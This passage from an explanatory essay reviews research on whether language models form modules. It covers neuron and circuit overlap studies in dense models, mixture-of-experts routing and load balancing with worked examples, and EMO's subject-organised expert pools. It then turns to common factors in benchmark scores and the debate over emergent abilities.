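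Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of connections that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model, even when everything outside the set receives activations from the wrong prompt. They required each circuit to recover at least 85% of the model's performance. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared circuits for grammar and word meaning with circuits for tasks such as recalling capital cities or tracking which object is in which box.

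The circuits for two language tasks typically overlapped by 15%, compared with 11% for a language task and another kind of task. This gives little support to the idea of a single language region. The division was clearer when the researchers tested each task's circuit on other tasks. On a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance, language circuits typically scored 0.11 on other language tasks. Circuits tested on tasks from the other group typically scored 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which group the circuit came from. Language circuits therefore did better on other language tasks than non-language circuits did, but they still did badly.

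The studies may disagree partly because they include different amounts of the network. Han and colleagues found the sharpest division among the top neurons. When they widened their lists from the top 0.05% to the top 5%, the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4. They point out that longer lists are bound to overlap more, but random lists at the 5% level would overlap by less than 3%, while lists from different domains overlapped by 10%. Hanna and colleagues, who included everything needed to recover most of a task's performance, also got a ratio of about 1.4. They counted connections instead of neurons, so the match may be a coincidence. But both results are consistent with each kind of task having a specialised core and sharing many other components.

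Both studies defined the domains in advance instead of deriving them from the models. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by having a program sort neurons and sample texts into groups at the same time, so that each group's neurons were most active on its own texts. But the program had to put every neuron in exactly one group, and it favoured groups of similar size. The results can therefore suggest what the groups are for, but not whether they are separate in the model.

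### What matched prompts leave out

Matched prompts are good at finding the neurons that distinguish one answer from another, but bad at finding machinery that a model uses in the same way for both. To decide whether an object floats, a model has to process the sentence, identify the question and prepare an answer. The neurons that do this may be about equally active for a rubber duck and an iron chain, in which case their scores will be close to zero. If a general reasoning system contributed to every task, much of it could therefore be missing from all 46 lists.

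AlKhamissi and colleagues say that disabling a model's language units leaves it unable to do any task presented in words, but Han and colleagues found that disturbing the top language neurons lowered accuracy in other domains by less than half a point. This apparent contradiction may come from how each study identified its neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with nonsense, which should pick out neurons needed for reading anything. Han and colleagues compared one grammatical sentence with another, which should pick out neurons for particular points of grammar. A model has to read a question about buoyancy to reason about it, but that reasoning depends little on whether a noun is singular.

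Han and colleagues also examined only the feed-forward neurons, and only at the last position before the answer. They didn't test the attention components, which could be more widely shared. Their prompts were short and called for an immediate answer, while much of what people value in current models involves long tasks that mix several kinds of reasoning. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025. All are dense rather than mixture-of-experts models, and none is a frontier model.

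The study gives fairly strong evidence that dense models form specialised parts, but very little about whether they also form a general one. Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared internal format inside language models, called the J-space, which could be a general part.

### Watching the division form

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, from scratch. They applied attribution patching after every training step, each using about two million pieces of text. They used 14 tasks, with eight in language, four in physical reasoning and two in social reasoning.

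Their main result concerns two nearly identical tasks. Both test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "that" or "those", one with regular nouns ("boy", "boys") and the other with irregular ones ("axis", "axes"). Before the first training step, when all the weights were still random, the two tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons. This was about 3.6 times a baseline that Li and Li took from less closely matched versions of the task. (They used the top 1% of neurons and a different overlap measure, so these figures aren't comparable with the 12.9% above.)

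The overlap between the two tasks' top neurons stayed roughly level for 17 steps and then rose in two jumps. In one run the first jump came at steps 18 to 25 and the second at about step 80, after which the tasks shared more than half of their top neurons. The jumps came at similar times in the other run. The set of shared neurons kept changing. In the first run, 165 neurons were shared at both step 24 and step 80, while more than 1,100 moved in or out of the shared set at least three times.

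The jumps occurred only in language, the one domain where the model was improving. It hardly learned the physical and social tasks, and except briefly around step 20, physical tasks shared no more neurons with one another than with tasks from other domains. This fits the GPT-2 result, but it compares one domain that the model learned with two that it mostly didn't. Even within language, the model learned a version of the agreement task with an adjective before the noun much later and only weakly.

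The overlap at step 0 is a problem for the method. A network with random weights has no skills, and so no parts that specialise in them, yet attribution patching still identifies neurons that two tasks appear to share. Li and Li describe this as a statistical alignment between the prompts, the random weights and the answer words, but they don't know exactly how it arises. In a side experiment with artificial prompts, changing only the answer word replaced about 85% of the neurons on a list.

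Some of the overlap in large models might have the same source. The answers to arithmetic tasks are numbers, and the answers to many social tasks are feelings. Han and colleagues controlled for similarity in meaning between the prompts, but not between the answers. The answer words can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 received the same ones and didn't separate the reasoning domains. But Han and colleagues didn't report the best baseline, an untrained copy of each of the six models. The ablation results are less vulnerable to this objection, because an untrained model has no accuracy to lose.

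Li and Li go too far in concluding that the need to keep tasks from interfering with each other "cannot be the origin" of the division because some of the pattern exists before there is any learning to interfere with. The pattern present before learning was an overlap between two versions of one grammar exercise, not a division between language and reasoning. Interference could still explain why the overlap later grew, or why a larger model separates physical from social reasoning.

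The study is also small, covering two training runs of one small model that stop very early in training, and its main result comes from one grammatical construction. Li and Li say that some of their audit files are missing, and they haven't yet run a planned test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The study is good evidence that attribution patching needs an untrained baseline, since a single counterexample is enough for that, but weak evidence about how specialisation develops in models generally.

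### Do these count as modules?

All six models clearly have functional specialisation, the loosest sense of "module". Different neurons contribute to different kinds of task, and nobody assigned these roles. This is a more serious counterexample to step 2 of the four-step argument than the small face network, because these models can do a wide range of things.

The models also largely have modules in the sense that matters most for machines, which is that researchers can damage or change one part with little effect on the others. Disturbing the neurons most important to one domain did about ten times more harm inside that domain than outside it. This separation is clearest for language and formal reasoning and weakest for social reasoning. It also holds only for the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues disturbed the top 5% in one model, accuracy on tasks in other domains fell by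 about 17 points.

For step 1, Han and colleagues suggest that modules may be a general principle of intelligent systems, since both brains and language models have them. They compare this to wings evolving separately in birds and bats. But the models learned from text written by people, whose minds may already divide the world into physical and social matters. The six models also share a basic design and probably much of their training text, so they are closer to one independent case than to six. Showing that general intelligence *needs* this division would require trying to train an equally capable model without it, and no experiment has done that. Earlier work had already shown that small networks can specialise without any pressure to save energy, and this result extends that finding to large models.

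The findings do not support the idea that these are Fodor-modules. A Fodor-module is encapsulated, meaning that it can use only limited information, and ablation measures only the effect of disabling a part. The design of a transformer also makes strict encapsulation unlikely. Hanna and colleagues explain that each component receives the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a neuron that helps with physical reasoning can in principle use anything earlier neurons have computed about grammar or people's motives. Researchers could test whether it does by changing a social fact that bears on a physical question, such as whether the person who said the ice was thick enough to walk on had a reason to lie, and checking whether the physical-reasoning neurons respond.

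## Designed compartments and learned contents in mixture-of-experts models

All six models that Han and colleagues examined were dense, so nobody had divided them into parts before training. Many of today's leading models are instead mixture-of-experts models (MoEs), in which a router sends each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The name suggests a panel of specialists, much like the combination of "idiot savants" that Tooby recommended. If engineers had to decide what each expert was for, MoEs would support step 2 of the four-step argument, that people must design the specialised parts and fit them together.

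### How a router chooses experts

An MoE keeps the attention part of each transformer layer but, in most layers, replaces the single feed-forward network with several, which have the same structure and different weights. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies x by a table of learned weights to get one score, s, for each expert.
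2. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j), where the sum runs over all the experts.
3. The router picks the k experts with the highest probabilities.
4. Those experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a weight based on its probability.

Suppose there are four experts, their scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing by this total gives probabilities of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts 1 and 2 process the token, and experts 3 and 4 do no work. Some models use 0.64 and 0.24 as the weights, while others rescale them to add up to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs 3 and expert 2 outputs −1, the layer's output in a rescaling model is 0.73 × 3 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.92. (Real outputs are lists of thousands of numbers.)

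Gradient descent trains the router together with the rest of the network, and the designers don't specify which expert should handle which tokens. If giving expert 1 more weight would have reduced the error, the update raises expert 1's score for similar tokens.

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, found that routers left alone come to favour the same few experts, the kind of collapse that Rossigneux and Haroun had to prevent in their small network. Most developers now add a load-balancing loss to the prediction error:

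L = n × Σ f_i × P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With four experts and two chosen per token, perfectly even use makes every f_i 1/2 and every P_i 1/4, so L = 2. If every token had the scores in the example, experts 1 and 2 would each get every token, and L would be 4 × (0.64 + 0.24), or about 3.5. Reducing L therefore lowers the probabilities of overused experts.

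### Why engineers use the design

Engineers mainly adopted MoEs to save computation. The amount a model can store depends on its total number of parameters, but the computation needed to process a token depends only on the active ones. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a model with 47 billion parameters and eight experts in each layer. Only two experts per layer are active for any token, so the model uses 13 billion parameters at a time. On most tests, it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model with about five times as many active parameters. The design doesn't save memory in the same way, because all 47 billion parameters have to be loaded.

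*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) traces the idea to a 1991 paper on "adaptive mixtures of local experts" by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In most early versions, the mixture was the whole model. Shazeer and colleagues, including Hinton, made it one layer of a larger network and activated only a few experts at a time. They trained models with about the same computation per word but different numbers of experts. The largest had 4,096 experts, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 24% lower than ordinary models achieved with the same computation.

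By 2026 the design was very common. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls it the dominant choice for scaling language models, and *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) names Google's Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 as examples. Its use is harder to determine among developers that keep their designs secret.

### Do the experts divide the work by subject?

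Jiang and colleagues checked whether Mixtral's experts had specialised in subjects such as mathematics, biology or philosophy. They ran text from several sources through the model and counted how often the router chose each expert in the first, middle and last layers. To their surprise, the counts were very similar for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The counts differed only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, and the difference was slight.

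The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text. For example, indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers. *ST-MoE* (2022) had similarly reported that experts trained on text in many languages specialised in things like numbers, proper names, or conjunctions and articles, but not in any one language.

In 2026 several teams re-examined whether experts specialise. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal vectors and not necessarily expertise in a subject. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts do specialise, but in tasks much narrower than a subject. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it changed the model's internal state the most, and had a language model describe in one sentence what the expert does. One expert in OLMoE, an open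 model, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Another completes chemical names, and a third works mostly on patents and legal documents. One in Qwen3 responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

They tested each label by having a language model use it to tell ten passages that activated the expert from ten that activated others. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8 out of 1. F1 combines the share of chosen passages that were right with the share of right passages that were chosen. They also tested OLMoE with new sentences written from the labels alone. An expert usually contributed strongly to the predicted word in sentences written for it, and in 80% of cases the router didn't select it at all for sentences written for other experts.

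Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons in MoEs often detect a single concept, while dense models spread concepts over more neurons. However, the comparison favors the MoEs. They reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gave the MoEs many more candidates, and the router had already filtered the tokens that each expert saw.

### One expert, many unrelated topics

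In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) replied in October that an expert usually handles a collection of narrow, largely unrelated topics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They sorted the features by meaning into about 50 clusters.

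The 20 features of a purely specialized expert should all fall into one of the 50 clusters, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 50 × (1 − 0.98^20) = 16.6 clusters. The actual average was 11.3 clusters per expert in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to instructions in the programming language C and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues think it is useful for one expert to handle topics that seldom appear together, such as recipes and C code. The expert can learn both with little risk of confusing them, whereas topics that often appear together would be more likely to interfere with each other.

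The cluster count can understate specialization. It gives every cluster equal weight, so an expert used mostly for one subject and occasionally for ten others would still score 11. And with 50 clusters, an expert specializing in medicine might cover several, such as anatomy, diseases and drugs. But an average of 11 is still closer to random than to a single subject.

Lasy and colleagues also tested the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues on ordinary text instead of the text where each expert responds most strongly. The labels scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Part of the drop comes from a harder test, because only 15% of the passages were correct answers, compared with half in the original. Saying "yes" every time would score 0.26 on the new test and 0.67 on the original. Even so, the low scores suggest that a label can describe what an expert does most strongly and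 miss much of what else it does. Explanations that listed many features scored higher, at 0.49 and 0.60, but still left much of the routing unexplained.

In November, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offered a way to reconcile these findings. They looked at individual neurons inside the experts of six MoEs, and scored each by how much it added to its layer's output on a given kind of text. The texts included chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and computer code. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind:

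| | Share of top neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Two samples of the same kind of text | 58–74% |
| Two different kinds of text | 15–24% |
| Two random sets | about 6% |

The neurons do specialise by kind of text, but each expert contains a mix of them. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that made the top list for only one kind of text. For any given kind, they found that between 13% and 23% of experts had an unusually large share of these neurons. Those experts together held most of the neurons for that kind, and the router sent them more tokens of that kind, but they also held neurons for other kinds. This explains how one team can find a "medical" expert and another can find that no expert is purely medical.

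Some of this specialisation is by task format rather than subject. On the same subject, multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks shared 35% of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format.

This closely resembles what Han and colleagues found in dense models, where neurons specialised for different domains sat side by side in the same layers. In both kinds of model, the division of labour forms mainly among neurons. The boundaries that engineers put between experts influence it but don't determine it. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMoE through its training and found that the experts that mattered most for a kind of text changed little from one saved version to the next, while the neurons inside them kept reorganising. Between the first and last versions from pre-training, the rankings of the neurons had a correlation of only 0.34.

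### How load balancing can scatter a subject

Experts may fail to specialise by subject partly because the training method discourages it. A load-balancing loss pushes the router to use the experts evenly across the tokens included in the calculation. Large training runs split each batch of text among many chips, and many training programs calculate the loss separately on each chip, which may hold only one sequence of text at a time. If that sequence comes from a chemistry paper, the loss penalises the router for sending most of it to a few chemistry experts. If the calculation covered hundreds of documents, the router could send chemistry to some experts and law to others while still using all the experts evenly overall.

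Falke and colleagues, at Amazon, tested this with Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Korean, Hebrew and Thai. Their small model had 32 experts and used four for each token, so each language could have its own group of four. They trained 98 versions, varying the balancing method, its strength, and the number of sequences it covered, from 1 to 64. When they balanced over one sequence, the experts could be evenly used or specialised by language, but not both. Balancing over more sequences reduced this conflict, and made far more difference than the choice of method. In a model 35 times larger, trained on ordinary data, balancing over more sequences also reduced the prediction error, especially on mathematics and scientific papers.

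They also tried assigning tokens to experts by hand. Sending every token to its own language's experts gave the worst results, probably because digits, punctuation and many names appear in every language. But when they assigned only the most distinctive half of the tokens and let the router place the rest, the model did better than with any fully learned router. Some human knowledge of where the boundaries lie can evidently help, at least when the boundaries are as clear as the one between Thai and Hebrew.

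Human labels also helped on more ordinary text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models*, argue that specialisation should not be left to chance. They labelled their training text with 49 topics and added a term to the loss that rewards the router for using different experts for different topics. Their largest model, with 15 billion parameters, improved from an average of 35.6 to 36.7 on seven tests. It reached 36.3 with only three labels (English, Chinese and mathematics). These are small gains on multiple-choice tests where guessing would score about 25. The labels specify only which texts belong together, not which expert should handle a topic or how.

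### EMO: specialists without subject labels

A model can also form groups of experts for particular subjects without any labels. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, start from the observation that the words of one document usually concern the same subject. A survey, *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), had noted that experts tend to group by topic when the router makes a single decision for a whole input, and in finer ways when it decides token by token. EMO combines the two:

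1. The router calculates its usual probabilities for every token in a document, and the training program averages them over the document.
2. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. The program sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. Each token then goes to its top k experts within the pool.

In the earlier example, the token would normally go to experts 1 and 2. Suppose most tokens in the rest of the document would go to experts 1, 3 and 4, and the pool holds only three experts. Expert 2 is then unavailable, so the token goes to experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.84 and 0.11. Over many documents, experts that share a pool learn from the same kinds of text, and nobody decides what those kinds are.

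Wang and colleagues had to balance the experts' load over many documents at once, because balancing over a few conflicted with the pools and made training unstable. They also chose each document's pool size at random. A model trained with a fixed pool size of 32 worked well with 32 experts but worse with any other number.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on, and each token uses eight. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens, and trained a standard MoE with the same architecture on the same data. With all experts available, the two models scored about the same:

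| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests (average) | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with free answers (average) | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues' claim that EMO matches the standard model is roughly right, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five measures, so the pools may slightly reduce performance.

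The models differed much more when Wang and colleagues removed most of their experts. For each subject area in MMLU, they used sample questions to find which experts the router favoured, then discarded the rest. With 25% of its experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so the standard model had by then lost most of its advantage over guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing which experts to keep didn't prevent this.

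The difference also appears in the models' answers to mathematics problems. In one problem, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two-thirds as long, and the model had to work out how much longer Harry slept. With only eight experts left in each layer, the standard model printed "2005" over and over. EMO, also with eight, reached the correct answer of three hours, though its working was muddled.

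To see what the experts had learned, Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by which experts processed them. The groups were things like prepositions, proper names and definite articles in the standard model, and health, news reporting, and US politics and elections in EMO. Organisation by subject is also consistent with an exception in the results. On MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of general questions, small sets of EMO's experts did worse than small models trained from scratch. If the experts are organised by subject, no small set should be good at everything, and Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages for that reason.

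EMO's groups of experts come close to being modules in the sense that matters most for machines, since one can remove three-quarters of the experts with little effect on the model's performance in a given subject. This shows that the remaining experts are sufficient for that subject, but not that removing them would erase the model's knowledge of it, because other experts might hold some of the same knowledge. A developer who tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model by removing the biology experts might therefore leave some of it behind. Wang and colleagues suggest this use but didn't test it.

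EMO is also a weak model by 2026 standards, solving only about one in eight of the school mathematics problems. Larger models have more to learn and often have many more experts, and nobody has shown whether the pools would reduce performance more or less at that size.

### Domains that people assign

Other designs come closer to what step 2 describes, because people choose what each expert is trained on. In Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), developers make copies of a language model, train each copy on one domain, such as mathematics or code, and merge the copies into a single MoE. FlexOlmo also trains experts on separate datasets and then combines them.

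Wang and colleagues object that assigning data by hand requires labelled data, that the boundaries between domains are often unclear, and that fixed domains limit how well the whole model performs. These concerns are reasonable, and two of the three researchers also worked on FlexOlmo. But their main comparisons are with standard and dense models, not BTX or FlexOlmo. Unlike EMO, assigning data by hand also lets the owner of private data train an expert on it without sharing the data, and later withdraw that expert.

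Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners splits the layers of an existing language model into four experts, meant to correspond to brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Its developers first train these experts on examples chosen to match each role, and later train the whole model together. Although people choose the roles in advance, the social expert still learns from examples how to work out what someone is feeling, starting from a model that had already learned a good deal about people.

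### What is left for the designer

Tooby thought specialised programs were hard to combine because they had to be matched to problems and given a common format. An MoE largely avoids both difficulties. The router learns which experts to use, and Mixtral's routers together have only about a million of the model's 47 billion parameters. The experts share a format from the start because every expert in a layer takes the same list of numbers as input and adds its output to the same place.

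People still make important decisions, such as how many experts there are, how many each token uses, and how widely to balance the load. EMO shows that one extra rule can determine whether the experts end up organised around prepositions or politics. But none of these choices contains any knowledge of prepositions or politics. Step 2 is therefore wrong about MoEs if it means that people must design what each part does. People do design the compartments and the training pressures, and these strongly affect how cleanly the contents divide, so a weaker version of Step 2 is true.

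Even a clean division of experts by subject seems to be optional, since it made the model easier to use in part but not more capable, at least at this size. With only a quarter of its experts, the standard MoE answered questions on a subject much less well than EMO did. With all of them, it scored slightly higher than EMO on most tests.

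## Whether abilities rise together in test scores and can be foreseen

Studies of neurons and experts show how a model divides its work, but people who use or regulate models mostly see test scores. Those scores bear on the four-step argument in two ways. First, they can help show whether abilities trade off against one another, as Tooby's iron law suggests, or whether one training process raises many of them together, as the rival view suggests. Second, if developers can predict which abilities a training run will produce, general AI is less likely to arrive without warning, even if nobody designs its parts.

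### A pattern in people's test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, meaning that every pair of scores in a set of tests correlates positively. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between different tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs, deer and orangutans.

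Spearman proposed that a single quantity, g, lay behind the pattern. One way to estimate it is to look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a close relative, first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test.) If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, the first component's share of all the differences is

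share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K

With ten tests and a correlation of r = 0.47 between them, the first principal component explains 52% of the variance in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would explain 10%. Psychologists usually find 40 to 50%.

Psychologists disagree about why scores on different mental tests rise together. Spearman thought all the tests drew on one capacity, a kind of mental energy. Later psychologists suggested that the cause was the speed or efficiency of neurons, or a particular network of frontal and parietal brain regions.

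Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can rise together without any shared capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests then have about 25 processes in common, and their scores correlate at 25/50 = 0.5, about what psychologists observe in people. Newer theories develop or add to this idea. Mutualism, for example, holds that abilities help each other grow, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

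In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g, which people tend to conflate. Psychometric g summarizes how scores vary, and hardly anyone disputes it. Psychological g is a proposed cause of the scores, and theories like Thomson's deny that it exists. A strong psychometric g is therefore compatible with a mind made of many parts, even in humans, where psychologists first measured g.

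### The same pattern in language models

Scores on different tests rise together more strongly in language models than in people. Ilić and Gignac took 591 models from the public site Hugging Face, after removing thousands of near-copies, and compared their scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Krakauer puts the first factor's share of the variance in their data at about 66%. Models with more parameters tended to have a higher general score, although each increase in size helped less than the last.

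Studies of newer models have found the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of the leaderboard's 12 tests are meant to imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use software tools, and these four didn't form a separate factor.

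| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, and Zhu counted one model at several settings as several models, so the differences between rows don't mean much. But none of the shares is close to the 40 to 50% found in people. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% for another collection.

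All 66 pairs of Zhu's 12 tests correlate positively, which counts against the iron law as a claim about whole models. If the law applied to whole models, a model that got better at mathematics should get worse at something else, and some pairs of tests should correlate negatively. Tooby could reply that his law is about single programs, and that a large model may contain many programs that training improves together. That reply seems only partly right to me, because it keeps the law but gives up the claim that people must combine the programs.

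### Newer models are better at everything

Some of the common factor comes from comparing old models with new ones. If developers improved models' abilities in law, chemistry and programming through three unrelated efforts, and made progress on all three every year, a model from 2019 would score lower than a model from 2025 on every test. The scores would correlate almost perfectly even though the abilities had nothing in common. The research group Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between tests from the same category. It warns that tests taken by models from a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

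Researchers can subtract the effect of date, or of size, and see what is left:

- Krakauer removed the trend over time from five tests. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first factor's share from 90% to 77%.
- Zhu did the same with 12 tests, and the first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error is wide enough to include no fall at all.
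- Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, removed the effect of model size from 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

So date and size explain part of the pattern, but a good deal remains after correcting for them. The correction may also remove too much. As Zhu points out, later models really are better, so subtracting the effect of date removes real progress along with any spurious part of the pattern.

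Shared training data could produce much of the rest. Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and a developer who gathers more and cleaner text gets more material on both law and chemistry. The model then improves at both, even if it learns them separately. Developers also know which tests the public watches and try to raise scores on all of them.

Saturated tests can weaken the correlation between scores even when models have not specialised. Once the leading models all score above 90% on a test, the remaining gaps between them are small and may come from mistakes in the questions.

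The size of the factor also depends on the statistical method, and a respectable method can probably be found to support the claim that models have one ability, or five. Kearns was studying construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In a plain analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. When he transformed the scores to account for how they flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%. He presents the breakup of the dominant factor as a benefit of building model size into the analysis, but the transformation alone gave nearly the same result. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to newer models, the first factor grew instead, to 92%.

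### Did reasoning models break up the factor?

Krakauer also looked at each period of AI development separately, using four tests: exam questions in many subjects, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
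| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that abilities rose together while everyone relied on making models bigger, and began to diverge when developers started adding new methods.

That may be true, but the last row is very weak evidence for it because it contains only four models. Random scores would still give the first factor about 60% on average, because four models can't differ in many independent ways. Krakauer acknowledges there are too few models to confirm a second factor. When he pooled the models from all periods, the first factor never fell below 90%.

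He also subtracted the general factor from the five-test data and found that the leftover scores mostly correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden, but the subtraction alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25. The five tests count almost equally towards the factor, so once it is removed, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a positive score on one test must be offset by negative scores on others.

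His figures with the time trend removed are more convincing, because they could have come out high or low. School mathematics and programming still correlated at 0.90, and competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions at 0.86. School mathematics and PhD-level science correlated at only 0.47, so the skills seem to form two loose groups within the overall pattern.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a different division. Models that scored high on the largest component after the general factor did better on tests of operating a computer, and worse on tests of vision and advanced mathematics, than their general capability would predict. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on, which suggests that a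 developer's choices can make a model's abilities develop unevenly.

### Why a common factor doesn't show what is inside

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce these scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that each take separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them and developers can afford the work. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

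Whether or not test scores share a common factor, they don't settle whether models contain modules, because the common factor describes differences between models and a module is part of a single model. Suppose a developer builds a small, a medium and a large model, each made of two separate networks, one for law and one for chemistry, and both networks improve with size. Law and chemistry scores will rise together across the three models, although the two networks share nothing. Now suppose the developer takes a single undivided design and trains some copies mainly on law and others mainly on chemistry. The scores will correlate negatively, although no copy has separate parts. Han and colleagues' finding that dense models use largely different neurons for different kinds of reasoning is therefore compatible with a strong common factor.

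Epoch AI suggests one way to tell the deep world from the contingent one: find a test of something unusual that developers haven't trained for, and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came close to this. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can no longer hold one.

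The results are mixed. A model's average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard tests, as we would expect in the deep world. But on a harder version of the box game that used only pictures, several models scored close to zero, while people averaged 0.88 out of 1. Adding a written description of the same information raised one of GPT-5's scores from 0.63 to 0.99. Skill at completing visual patterns had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average on standard tests.

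Ten models is a small sample, and they date from 2025, so newer ones may well have closed the gap. The standard tests are also mostly written. If they included more questions with pictures, or more of any other kind that models do poorly on, the general factor would probably look smaller. Dhar and colleagues make a related point about tests meant to measure intelligence itself. Models that scored higher on the ARC-AGI puzzles were not always the ones people preferred to use.

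### Are new abilities sudden?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, including multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. This worried people concerned about safety, because it suggested that tests on small models could give no warning of what a larger one would do.

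In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Tokens right, on average | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
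|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 out of 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 out of 10 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 out of 10 | 60% |

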